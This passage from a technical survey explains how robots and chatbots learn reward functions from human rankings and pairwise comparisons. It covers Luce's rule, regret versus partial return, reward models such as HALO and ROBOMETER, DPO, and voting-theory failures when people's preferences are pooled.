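The difference in reward was not statistically significant with so few participants. They rated the group interface as more efficient but harder to use, and one who did very well with both interfaces said that pairs were less mentally demanding. The 12.8% error rate for pairs is close to the one in eight estimated from repeated answers in *FARPLS*, although participants here were applying someone else's rule.

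The 86.7% gain overstates the extra information because several of the preferences come from a single judgement, as when a ranking is split into pairs. When Kompatscher and colleagues limited each method to the same number of preferences in a simulation, groups that the computer suggested led to worse robots than pairs did (p = 0.035). Groups that a simulated user found by exploring did better than the suggested groups, but their lead over pairs was not significant.

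*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes this idea further by building a long ranked list from pairwise answers. Placing a new clip takes several comparisons, but the robot can then infer that the clip beats everything below it. A list of M clips yields on the order of M / log M preferences per answer, compared with one for independent pairs. The gain depends on people answering consistently, since one early mistake can misplace a clip relative to many others. The paper also limits the length of each list, because a single long list covers fewer distinct clips for the same number of answers.

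The difficulty of the scene may matter more than the number of clips. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025), five people judged which of two traffic simulations looked more realistic, across 500 pairs. The average time per pair rose from 0.7 seconds to 42.1 seconds as the researchers added road users. The researchers estimated that one person would need about 633 days to label all the data in their experiments, although they describe the timing study as limited.

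*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which is about assistive robots for people with paralysis, argues that judging every possible pair causes severe physical and mental fatigue, and that even well-chosen queries demand too much of these users. The 351 banana clips form 61,425 pairs, more than anyone could judge. A method that treats each pair as a separate question, without assuming that preferences are transitive, would therefore struggle.

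The same paper gives an example of why such a method might be useful. A user prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles her. A single reward function can describe her preferences if it includes a feature for the combination of speed and silence, so they don't really violate transitivity. A robot that used only a weighted sum of speed and silence could not represent these preferences and might treat her consistent answers as noise.

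### Comparing ways to fit the same rankings

Researchers do not always fit the full Plackett-Luce formula to the rankings they collect. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) had people rank signals for a modified Kuri robot, split each ranking into pairs and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the pairs. *Improving through Interaction*, which has the same lead author, kept the rankings whole.

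*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* compares the two approaches directly. Its rankings came from GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, rather than from people or the formula. The model ranked three, four or five still frames of a simulated arm by how far the task had progressed. The researchers trained one reward model on the full rankings and another on the pairs within them, then trained the arm with each. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

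| Task | Frames ranked | Full ranking | Split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Close a door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press a button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| | 5 | 26% | 7% |

Splitting did better in six of the nine comparisons, but no difference was significant after correcting for multiple tests. The largest difference, in the button-pressing task with five frames, had a p-value of 0.045 before correction and 0.405 after. With only five runs and standard errors of up to 22 percentage points, the experiment could have missed quite large differences.

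Even a clear result would provide little evidence for or against Luce's axiom, because the two methods assume the same probabilities for every pair. LESS, normal errors and the Mallows model would be better alternatives to test, because they make different predictions about people. One could fit each model to the same human rankings and compare their predictions on rankings not used for fitting.

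The banana study has suitable data for one such test. Its 13 pairs of participants ranked 325 randomly chosen sets of six clips. About 43% of such sets contain at least two clips with the same shelf, speed and grip, which differ only in where on the shelf the banana ends up. If people treat these near-copies as a group, they will rank them next to each other more often than the fitted Plackett-Luce model predicts. Roughly 140 rankings of this kind should be enough to show a strong tendency to group similar clips.

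## Experiments on what people judge when they compare trajectories

The Plackett-Luce formula turns one score per trajectory into ranking probabilities, whatever the score measures. If a robot assumes that a person scores a trajectory by what happens along it, but she scores it by where it leads, the robot can learn the wrong reward function even if her answers satisfy Luce's axiom exactly.

This is a minor worry for the banana clips, because each clip shows a whole placement and the reward function scores the whole clip. The weight on dropping nothing can therefore include the trouble of picking up the fruit afterwards. The worry is bigger when a robot shows people short segments of longer behaviour and tries to infer a reward for every step, so that it can plan with those rewards. Much of the research on learning from human preferences works this way.

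### Three scores for one pair of paths

Suppose a delivery van is on a straight road with seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. It starts on cell 3 and loses 1 point with every move. Reaching cell 7 earns 50 points and ends the task. Cell 1 has a coin that earns the van 1 point each time it lands there, which only offsets the point lost on that move. A person compares a segment in which the van moves left twice and reaches the coin with one in which it moves right twice.

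*Partial return* is the sum of the rewards along the segment. It is −1 for the left path, because the coin's reward cancels the penalty for the second move, and −2 for the right path.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed *regret* instead, which measures how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour. Let V*(s) be the most reward the van can still collect from cell s. If every move has a certain outcome, then

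regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

Cell 3 is four moves from the destination, so V* there is 50 − 4 = 46. The left path ends six moves from the destination, where V* is 44, so its regret is 46 − (−1 + 44) = 3. The right path ends two moves away, where V* is 48, so its regret is 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus V(end), the reward the person expects afterwards. Her expectation may be wrong. If she understands the road, the left path scores 43 and the right path scores 46. If she thinks the road wraps around, so that a van leaving cell 1 on the left comes out at the destination, she expects 49 more points from cell 1, and the left path scores 48.

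The table gives the probability that she picks the right path under the Luce-Shepard rule with β = 1. For regret, the lower score is better.

| Score | Left path | Right path | P(right path) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | 0.27 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Bootstrapped return, correct beliefs | 43 | 46 | 0.95 |
| Bootstrapped return, wrap-around belief | 48 | 46 | 0.12 |

Regret and bootstrapped return with correct beliefs give the same probability because both paths start on the same cell and V*(start) cancels. If both paths also reached the destination, partial return would give that probability too.

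Regret and bootstrapped return can rank trajectories differently when outcomes depend on chance. Regret compares each action's expected value with that of the best action, so a person who judges by regret would rate buying a lottery ticket poorly even if the ticket wins. Someone who judges by outcomes would prefer the winning ticket.

### How well each score predicts people's answers

Knox and colleagues taught participants a reward function, because nobody knows a participant's own. Participants learned to steer a van around a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards in dollars. A move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Coins earned $1, roadblocks cost $1, the destination paid $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50 and ended the trip. The researchers designed the task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would often struggle to find the best route.

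Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, mostly three moves long, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". Partial return and regret predict different preferences for many of the pairs. The researchers recruited 143 people online and excluded 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who preferred a crash with a sheep to no crash, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

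The table shows the average loss, or negative log-likelihood, on answers that the researchers held back from fitting. Each score had its own β. The last column converts the loss into the probability the model assigned to a typical answer.

| Score | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 53.8% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56.4% |
| Fitted weights on start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 57.8% |

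Regret did better, but neither score predicted individual answers well. One reason is that a "same" answer counts as half a vote for each path, so no model can get a loss below 0.693 on it.

The fitted weights are more informative than the ranking of the two scores. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the weight on the end state's value was 0.94 and the weight on the start state's value was −0.53. These two weights would be 0 and 0 if people judged by partial return, 1 and −1 if they judged by regret, and 1 and 0 if they judged by bootstrapped return with correct beliefs. People therefore gave nearly full weight to where a segment led, which is strong evidence against partial return. Their weight on the start state was about halfway between the values for regret and bootstrapped return. This uncertainty does not affect a ranking query if all its clips start in the same state, because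 the start value cancels.

Knox and colleagues also found that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. So the advantage of regret doesn't come only from fitting β differently.

The participants had learned the exact rewards and the van's overall goal, which probably encouraged them to think ahead. People who watch an unfamiliar robot arm may not know what it could do next, so they might rely more on what they can see.

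### Rewards learned from the answers

Knox and colleagues then had a learning algorithm infer the hidden rewards from the human answers, once assuming partial return and once assuming regret. They split the 1,812 answers into equal parts, learned from each part separately, and tested the resulting route planner. On their scale, random driving scores 0, optimal driving scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal.

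Both versions always reached near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more. The regret version reached it more often with subsets of about 18 to 90 answers. Its average performance was significantly better at about 36 and 90 answers, but not at about 18 (p = 0.08).

Partial return did this well only after the researchers added pairs in which one segment ended early and set the reward after the end of a trip to zero. Using only the first 1,437 answers they collected, it scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while regret scored 0.999. In the pairs behind those answers, both segments always had the same number of moves before the trip ended, so adding a constant to the reward for every move changed both partial returns equally and left every predicted choice unchanged. But the constant can change what the van should do. The van should hurry to the destination if it loses 1 point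 per move, but drive around forever if it gains 1 point per move.

Regret doesn't have this weakness because the constant changes which moves are optimal, and so changes the predicted choices. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of answers based on regret always determines the set of optimal behaviours, whereas answers based on partial return sometimes do not. They also simulated people whose answers exactly followed one score or the other in 100 random grid worlds. With 30 answers per world, regret-based answers led to near-optimal driving in 83 worlds, and answers based on partial return did so in 73. The simulations show that regret-based answers are more useful to a robot, but they are not evidence that people answer this way.

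### Learning from the wrong score

If a person judges the van's paths by regret and follows the Luce-Shepard rule exactly, each path has the fixed value exp(−regret), so her choices obey the axiom.

Suppose also that the robot assumes partial return and has two weights to learn, one for moves and one for coins. The person picks the right-hand path over the left-hand one at odds of exp(3), or about 20 to one. Both paths have two moves, so only the coin can explain her choice. The robot concludes that a coin is worth −3 points to her, although it is worth +1.

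With more varied pairs, two weights could not reproduce all her choices, and the robot might at least detect the poor fit. But a robot with a separate reward for every combination of cell and move could fit her answers perfectly. It would set each move's reward to the negative of its regret, giving 0 for a move to the right, −2 for an ordinary move to the left and −1 for the move onto the coin.

*Optimal advantage* is regret with its sign reversed, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when it is treated as reward. On the original road, the van with these rewards would still drive to the destination. If someone opens a shortcut from cell 1 straight to cell 7, the left route becomes better, by 48 points to 46. But the learned rewards still subtract 3 points for going to cell 1 and nothing for going right, because they reflect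 which route was best on the original road rather than what the person wants.

The unknown constant makes this worse. If the robot happens to add 1.5 to every move, a move right scores 1.5 and a move back scores -0.5. The van then gains a point each time it goes back and forth, so it never delivers anything.

Always assuming regret is risky. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, a robot did worse when it treated partial-return answers as regret answers than when it made the opposite mistake. Marklund and Van Roy give a simple example of the first mistake. A robot can stay in a good state for a tiny penalty or move to a bad state for no immediate penalty, but every step in the bad state carries a penalty of 1. A person who judges single steps by partial return slightly prefers the move, because it has no immediate penalty. A robot that assumes regret infers that moving is the better decision,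 so it goes to the bad state.

### People with false beliefs

Knox and colleagues' definition of regret assumes that the person can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour. The person who thinks the road wraps around can't, and she prefers the left path because she expects it to bring the van out at the destination. A robot that knows the road is closed, and assumes that her preferences reflect regret, can explain her choice only by inferring some large reward on the left.

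Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by having the robot learn two functions from her choices, the reward r and her expectation V. If two segments end on the same cell, V cancels and her choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Choices between segments that end on different cells then show how much she expects from each cell. The robot can discard V, which contains her mistake, and plan with r and its own correct map. In the example, it would learn that she wants the van at the destination, and it would drive right.

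Their *Alignment Theorem* gives conditions under which this works. It assumes that some reward function describes the person's preferences among endless futures, including uncertain ones, and that she prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it to the one she imagines after the other. She may be wrong about how the world works and about what the robot will do next. Under these assumptions, some pair of functions r and V reproduces her preferences between segments, and the r in any such pair also describes her preferences among futures.

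The theorem requires that nothing in a segment affects the imagined long-run future. This is restrictive, because someone who has just watched a robot smash a plate may well believe that the plate is gone for good. The theorem also determines r only up to a constant added at each step. That constant is harmless when every future is endless, but it can matter a lot when a task can end, as Knox's van shows.

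Marklund and Van Roy work out which learning assumptions recover the person's goals from unlimited answers, given a robot that knows how the world works:

| Person chooses by | Robot assumes partial return | Robot assumes regret | Robot assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret | only if her beliefs are correct | only if her beliefs are correct | only if her beliefs are correct |
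| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption because it includes partial return as the special case in which V is zero everywhere. But it still fails when the person judges by regret and misunderstands the world.

The evidence for the method comes from a simulation without human participants. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One understood the grid and the other thought it wrapped around, so they made different choices. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward range. At 50 answers per session, each person would need about 300 sessions. Comparing only segments that end in the same state sped up learning, especially when the simulated person's expectations varied a lot between states.

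It is also unclear whether bootstrapped return describes people better than regret does. Knox and colleagues tried a version that used the correct V*, and rewards learned with it never did better than those learned with regret. This test was limited because the participants had learned how the grid worked and the algorithm did not estimate their beliefs. A better experiment would teach some participants false rules about the robot and check whether the same rewards could still be learned from their answers.

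### Changing people's answers to fit the model

A researcher could instead try to make people answer as the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this with the delivery task. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In one experiment, participants saw each segment's partial return or regret but were not told to use it. In another, participants learned to calculate one of the two scores, practised on 18 pairs and got feedback on the last 12. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

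The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended score, assuming that people always pick the better-scoring path.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return: control → intervention | Regret: control → intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed values | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
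| Question wording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Preferences in all four control groups matched regret better than partial return, which supports the earlier finding. The interventions made preferences match partial return much more closely, partly because the match was so poor to begin with. Displaying regret also made preferences match regret much better, but a robot can display either score only if it already knows the person's reward function.

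Training is more practical, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of rewording the question. After training, the partial-return group had to say which path had "the highest score so far" rather than which they preferred. Even then, a quarter of their answers did not match the score. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with the rule they had learned was 4.2, against 6.3 in the regret group. Training people to use partial return may therefore make their answers less noisy while asking them a question they consider the wrong one.

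Regret training did not carry over to a new task with spaceships and asteroids. Participants who had learned regret found it harder to stay focused than those who had learned partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculations tired them. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect either. In a version of the grid with random tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly shifted people towards regret, although it was meant to steer them towards a score based on where the path ended up.

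The groups in the training and wording experiments were very small, and the significance tests treat each of the several hundred answers as a separate observation. The training groups may also have differed in ability. The researchers excluded nine of the 19 people in each of the control and partial-return groups for poor comprehension or inattention, but only one of 11 in the regret group.

Closer agreement with a model did not always lead to better rewards. Showing either score helped the algorithm learn near-optimal driving more often, as did regret training. But partial-return training made the learned rewards worse, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial returns.

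### From pairs to rankings

All the human answers in these studies are pairwise comparisons. If the ranking postulate holds, the results about scores extend directly to rankings, with the same scores applying at every place in the ranking.

Suppose the person also sees a third path, on which the van moves right and then back to cell 3. Its partial return is −2 and its regret is 2. She ranks the paths right, back-and-forth, left with probability 0.62 if she judges by regret, but 0.06 if she judges by partial return. This ranking is therefore about 11 times as likely under regret as under partial return, while choosing right over left in the pair is 3.5 times as likely. When the rewards are known, rankings should thus also be an efficient way to find out which score people use.

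The problems with partial return also apply to rankings. If all the segments in a query have the same length, a constant reward per step cancels at every stage of the ranking. Likewise, if the segments all end in the same state, the person's expectations about the future cancel, and the ranking depends only on the rewards along the way. A robot could use such queries to learn rewards from someone with false beliefs.

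Pairwise data cannot show whether people use the same score throughout a ranking. Someone might choose the best path by where it leads but put another last because of a visible accident. Thinking ahead about six segments also takes more effort than about two, so people might judge by immediate outcomes when queries get longer. Researchers could test this by repeating the delivery experiment with rankings and fitting separate weights on start value, partial return and end value for each place in the ranking. If the weight on end value shrinks more than the weight on partial return, people are changing what they judge, not just answering less carefully.

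## Reward models trained on large preference datasets

When developers have thousands of answers from many people, they usually replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network that takes in a camera image, a video or a piece of text and outputs one number. The standard method is to fit the network by maximum likelihood, using its outputs as the rewards in Luce's rule, and then train a robot or chatbot to score well on this *reward model*. The datasets are far larger than those in the robot studies with human rankers, but developers mostly test whether the finished robot or chatbot works, and it can work even if people don't follow Luce's rule.

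### Ranked actions for a mobile robot

*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) used the Plackett-Luce formula to train a reward model for a wheeled robot that steers by camera. Given the current image, the model scores an action, which is a forward speed combined with a turning rate. The researchers annotated about 107,000 frames from an existing dataset of people steering robots around a university campus. They collected another 33,000 themselves, mostly from short runs that would have ended in a collision or other unsafe behaviour if they had continued.

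For each frame, an annotator answered five yes-or-no questions: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving badly. Annotators could carry their answers forward until the scene changed. The software then took the human driver's action as a reference, or a corrected action if the annotator had flagged danger. It combined five speeds and five turning rates into a grid of 25 actions around the reference, and ranked them by score. An action's score fell exponentially with its distance from the reference, and fell more slowly in directions the annotator favoured.

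A fixed rule, rather than a person, computed each ranking of the 25 actions, so the rankings contain none of the random error that the Plackett-Luce model describes. The formula is only a convenient way to teach the network an order. The rule is also unclear for dangerous frames, where it multiplies every score by a negative number. This would put the corrected action last, although the paper states that the reference action always comes first.

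The network's training minimises

−log P(ranking) + 2 × diversity term + 0.01 × size term + 0.05 × regression term

where P is the Plackett-Luce probability. The diversity term pushes the network to give dissimilar actions different rewards. The size term penalises large rewards, and the regression term pulls rewards towards the computed scores. Both keep the rewards finite even if the network reproduces every ranking.

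Seneviratne and colleagues tested the reward model by using it to train two kinds of driving policy, IQL and TD3-BC, and adding it to DWA, a classical planner. They compared the policies with ones trained on a hand-written reward, and tested VANP, an existing camera-based method. They ran each method ten times per setting. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal without a collision.

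| Method | Crosswalk | Low light | Glass hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO reward, IQL | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Hand-written reward, IQL | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| HALO reward, TD3-BC | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Hand-written reward, TD3-BC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HALO reward, DWA | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| DWA alone | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| VANP | 60 | 60 | not tested |

With IQL, the learned reward was clearly better than the hand-written one in low light and in the hallway. The difference at the crosswalk could easily be chance. DWA alone did at least as well as any other method in the first two settings, but it relies on a laser scanner, which could not detect the glass walls.

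These results provide little evidence about the Plackett-Luce loss, because Seneviratne and colleagues never compared it with another loss. The hand-written reward differs from HALO in its inputs, its source and how it was fitted. The researchers argue for the formula on computational grounds, because it avoids handling the 300 pairs in each ranking separately. A robot using a network trained on the separate pairs might have driven just as well.

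### Comparing two videos at once

Most other large reward models for robots do not use rankings. According to *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose models for robot arms, such as VLAC, RoboReward and RoboDopamine, learn from labels of task progress. A developer can label a successful demonstration by having progress rise steadily from 0 to 1, but the progress of a failed attempt at each moment is hard to judge.

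Liang and colleagues therefore added comparisons. They trained a network on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. It predicts progress after each frame, which serves as the reward, and also predicts which of two videos better follows a written instruction. The comparisons needed no new human judgements. Successful attempts rank above failed ones, videos of the requested task above videos of other tasks, and normal videos above those in which part of the action runs backwards.

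The researchers measured how well the final rewards ranked attempts at the same task, from failed to partly successful to successful. A score of 1 means the order is always right, and 0 means it is no better than chance.

| Training | Simulated tasks | New real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.92 | 0.64 |

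The comparisons helped even before the researchers added failed attempts. A robot arm that learned from the rewards improved from 20% to 85% success on one task, compared with 55% when it learned from RoboReward's scores.

None of this supports Luce's rule, because the network doesn't use it. The network processes both videos in a pair together, so for videos A, B and C, its odds for A over C need not equal its odds for A over B times its odds for B over C. It can even predict that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The labels also record whether a robot did its task, so they contain almost no information about personal taste.

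### From ranked answers to a chatbot

Developers of language models have the longest record of training reward models on human rankings. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on the 6 to 36 pairs from each ranking. Typical datasets now consist of pairwise comparisons rather than full rankings, according to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024).

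The Plackett-Luce formula also has a version that needs no separate reward model. It comes from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which researchers introduced in 2023. Developers usually want a chatbot to earn a high reward without drifting far from the original language model, so they subtract a penalty of strength α for the drift. If the original model gives answer x with probability π₀(x), the best new model gives it with a probability

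π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(R(x) / α)

Solving for the reward gives R(x) = α log[π(x) / π₀(x)] plus a constant, and the constant cancels in Luce's rule. A ranking of K answers then has the probability

the product, for i from 1 to K, of (π(xᵢ)/π₀(xᵢ))^α / [(π(xᵢ)/π₀(xᵢ))^α + … + (π(x_K)/π₀(x_K))^α]

Developers can adjust the chatbot directly to make the collected rankings more probable. Suppose the original model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the adjusted model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is 1. The ratios of the new probabilities to the original ones are 2, 1.2 and 0.4, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 2/3.6 × 1.2/1.6 = 0.42.

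This version makes every assumption of the Plackett-Luce model, including the ranking postulate. Splitting a ranking into pairs assumes less, but there is little evidence that the choice affects performance much. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* compared the two losses directly in robot-arm experiments and found no significant differences.

### What the fitted reward represents

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues prove in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) that if all the comparisons come from one annotator who follows Luce's rule, then with unlimited comparisons, the exponential of the fitted reward, exp(R(x)), becomes proportional to her *implicit preference distribution*. For three answers with values 6, 3 and 1, this distribution is 60%, 30% and 10%, which is also how often she would pick each answer if she saw all three.

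The finished chatbot need not follow this distribution. If developers simply maximise the reward, the chatbot always gives the first answer. With DPO, its probability of giving answer x is proportional to π₀(x) times the preference probability of x raised to the power 1/α. Suppose the original model gives the third answer 80% of the time and the others 10% each. With α = 1, the finished chatbot still gives the third answer 47% of the time, although the annotator likes it least. With α = 0.5, it gives the third answer 15% of the time and the first 68% of the time.

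The meaning of the reward changes if the answers come from people with different tastes. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine two people rating coffee, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. In their simulation, a reward model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee.

Suppose one person's rewards for iced, lukewarm and hot coffee are 0, −1 and −4, and another's are −4, −1 and 0. Lukewarm coffee beats iced coffee 27% of the time with the first person and 95% with the second, or 61% overall. It also beats hot coffee 61% of the time overall. The fitted reward for lukewarm coffee is therefore the highest, and it implies a 44% chance of choosing lukewarm coffee from the three. If the two people chose among all three, they would pick it only 27% of the time.

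Lukewarm coffee can be a reasonable choice if everyone has to drink the same coffee, because it has the highest average reward, −1 compared with −2 for the others. But it is a mistake to treat the fitted reward as a description of what any one person likes, and that mistake leaves people worse off when each could have had their own cup.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same pattern with a small language model. One simulated annotator preferred short sentences and another preferred long ones, and the model trained on their pooled answers produced many medium-length sentences. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model produced both. The researchers separated the two annotators in a toy problem without knowing who had given which answer, but the same method failed on the sentences.

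A reward learned from a single annotator can also be misleading if she follows a rule other than Luce's. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated an annotator whose preference distribution was a language model trained only on long sentences. Under Luce's rule, she preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time, because a long sentence's probability is a product of more word probabilities and is therefore usually lower. When the researchers adjusted each probability for sentence length, the figure fell to 5%. Since the same preference distribution can produce opposite answers, developers cannot recover it without knowing the annotator's choice rule.

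### One reward for people who disagree

Ge and colleagues ask whether a fitted reward combines people's preferences fairly, using two conditions from voting theory. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the reward ranks it higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, whenever some available reward function produces that ranking. They prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards can violate both conditions, as can many similar methods.

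Their proof uses six answers, but four are enough to show the idea. Suppose each answer has a score from 0 to 100 for detail and another for clarity:

| Answer | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

Eighty percent of people like detail and care twice as much about clarity, so they rank the answers A, B, D, C. The other 20% dislike detail and don't care about clarity, so they rank them D, C, B, A. Everyone prefers D to C. But if everyone compares every pair, the fitted reward weights are about 0.014 per point of detail and 0.008 per point of clarity, which puts C above D. The reward therefore contradicts a unanimous preference and doesn't reproduce the majority's ranking.

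This happens because C and D are so similar that the model predicts a nearly even split between them whichever comes first. Changing the weights to correct their order would make the other five comparisons fit worse. The people in the example never contradict themselves, so the error comes from fitting one set of weights to everyone.

The Pareto violation depends on the rewards being linear. If every answer can have its own reward, Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto optimality, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. A large network is linear only in the features its last layer receives, and developers usually train the earlier layers as well. The network may therefore have enough freedom to avoid many such violations.

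Even unrestricted rewards can contradict the majority's preferences. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers B, R, G and 40% rank them R, G, B. A majority prefers B to R and to G. But the fitted rewards follow the Borda count, which puts R first because R wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins 60%. Without G, B comes first.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports the same kind of reversal in simulations. The trained policy almost always chose the majority's favourite of two options, but switched to the other when there was a third. This violates the voting theorists' version of IIA, which concerns the group's result. Each person's preference between the first two options stayed the same, so the reversal is not evidence against Luce's axiom.

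The same work proposes a *maximal lottery*, which picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it in expected head-to-head votes. In the simulations, it chose the majority's favourite whether or not the third option was present.

Ge and colleagues propose a different fix, based on how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote. Their rule ranks first the answer with the most wins among those that some linear reward function can put first without contradicting a unanimous preference, then fills each later place the same way. In the four-answer example, this gives A, B, D, C. The rule satisfies both conditions and runs in polynomial time, but it requires the majority preference for every pair. It also ignores the size of the majorities, so the gaps between the resulting rewards mean little. Ge and colleagues present their results as theory and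 don't claim that their rule trains better chatbots.

### Answers that say the same thing

Language models often produce several answers that differ only in wording, so the duplicates problem arises easily. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how it can make a reward model favour the less popular kind of answer.

Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another. A query contains two answers of the first kind and one of the second, and people choose at random between answers of the kind they like. Each of the first two answers then gets 30% of the choices, and the third gets 40%. Luce's rule gives the third answer a reward 0.29 higher than the others, although most people would reject it if it were compared with either one alone. A chatbot trained to maximise this reward would give the minority's kind of answer every time.

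Xu and colleagues prove that this happens, given enough data, whenever the majority is too small for the number of answers it likes. If all the rewards were equal, Luce's rule would predict that people choose each kind as often as it appears. When the popular kind makes up 66% of the answers but gets only 60% of the choices, the fitted model lowers its reward. In queries with K answers that include both kinds, the average share of the popular kind is

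(ζ − ζᴷ) / (1 − ζᴷ − (1 − ζ)ᴷ)

where ζ is how often the original language model produces it. With two answers per query, this is always one half, so any majority wins. With four answers and ζ = 0.8, it is 66%, so a majority of 60% loses. A better original model makes the failure more likely, because it fills the queries with more answers of the popular kind.

The researchers also tested the effect on a real reward model, using the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. To simulate annotators, the researchers had GPT-4 pick the best answer, asking for an informative one 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. The simulated annotator chose an answer written by GPT-4 about 70% of the time, whether the query contained one such answer or three.

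The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of the test cases when it was trained on pairs. When it was trained on queries with three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The theory predicts this, since GPT-4's answers made up 75% of the options but were chosen only 70% of the time.

The experiment shows that the distortion can affect a practical network, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens with human annotators. The researchers reported results for only one question, built the imbalance into every query and used no human judgements. They also designed the simulated annotators to have two opposing tastes, so the result doesn't show that any single person violates the axiom.

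Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this may have other flaws. Whether the conversion works depends on what people were asked. The table shows the fitted reward of the minority's answer in the three-answer example, with the rewards of the other two set to zero. People who rank the answers put the kind they like first and order answers of the same kind at random.

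| Data | Reward of the minority's answer |
|---|---|
| Favourite of three, Luce's rule | 0.29 |
| Favourite of three, split into pairs | 0.29 |
| Full rankings, Plackett-Luce | −0.69 |
| Full rankings, split into pairs | −0.41 |
| Separate pairwise comparisons | −0.41 |

Converting a choice of favourite into pairwise comparisons does not change the estimate. A person who picks the minority's answer supplies two wins for it, while a person who picks one of the majority's two duplicate answers supplies only one win against it. With full rankings, each person in the majority supplies two wins against the minority's answer, and the estimate matches the one from separate comparisons. OpenAI's method for InstructGPT, which collects full rankings, therefore protects against duplicates, whereas collecting only favourites would not.

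The problem matters in practice because some products record only which option a user likes best. Xu and colleagues give the example of a customer-service tool that suggests several messages to a human agent, who sends one. The developers can use the agent's choice as training data, but they don't learn how the agent would have ranked the rest.

Some training methods fail even with pairwise comparisons. *Inclusive learning* uses the logarithm of the chatbot's probability of giving an answer as the reward for that answer, so that the chatbot reflects the range of people's tastes. Suppose 60% of people again like the first kind of answer, which has 10 possible wordings, and 40% like the second, which has 100. To match the pairwise choices, each wording of the first kind must be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. The chatbot then gives the first kind of answer only 13% of the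 time (15/115). Long messages can usually be worded in more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers even when most people want short ones.
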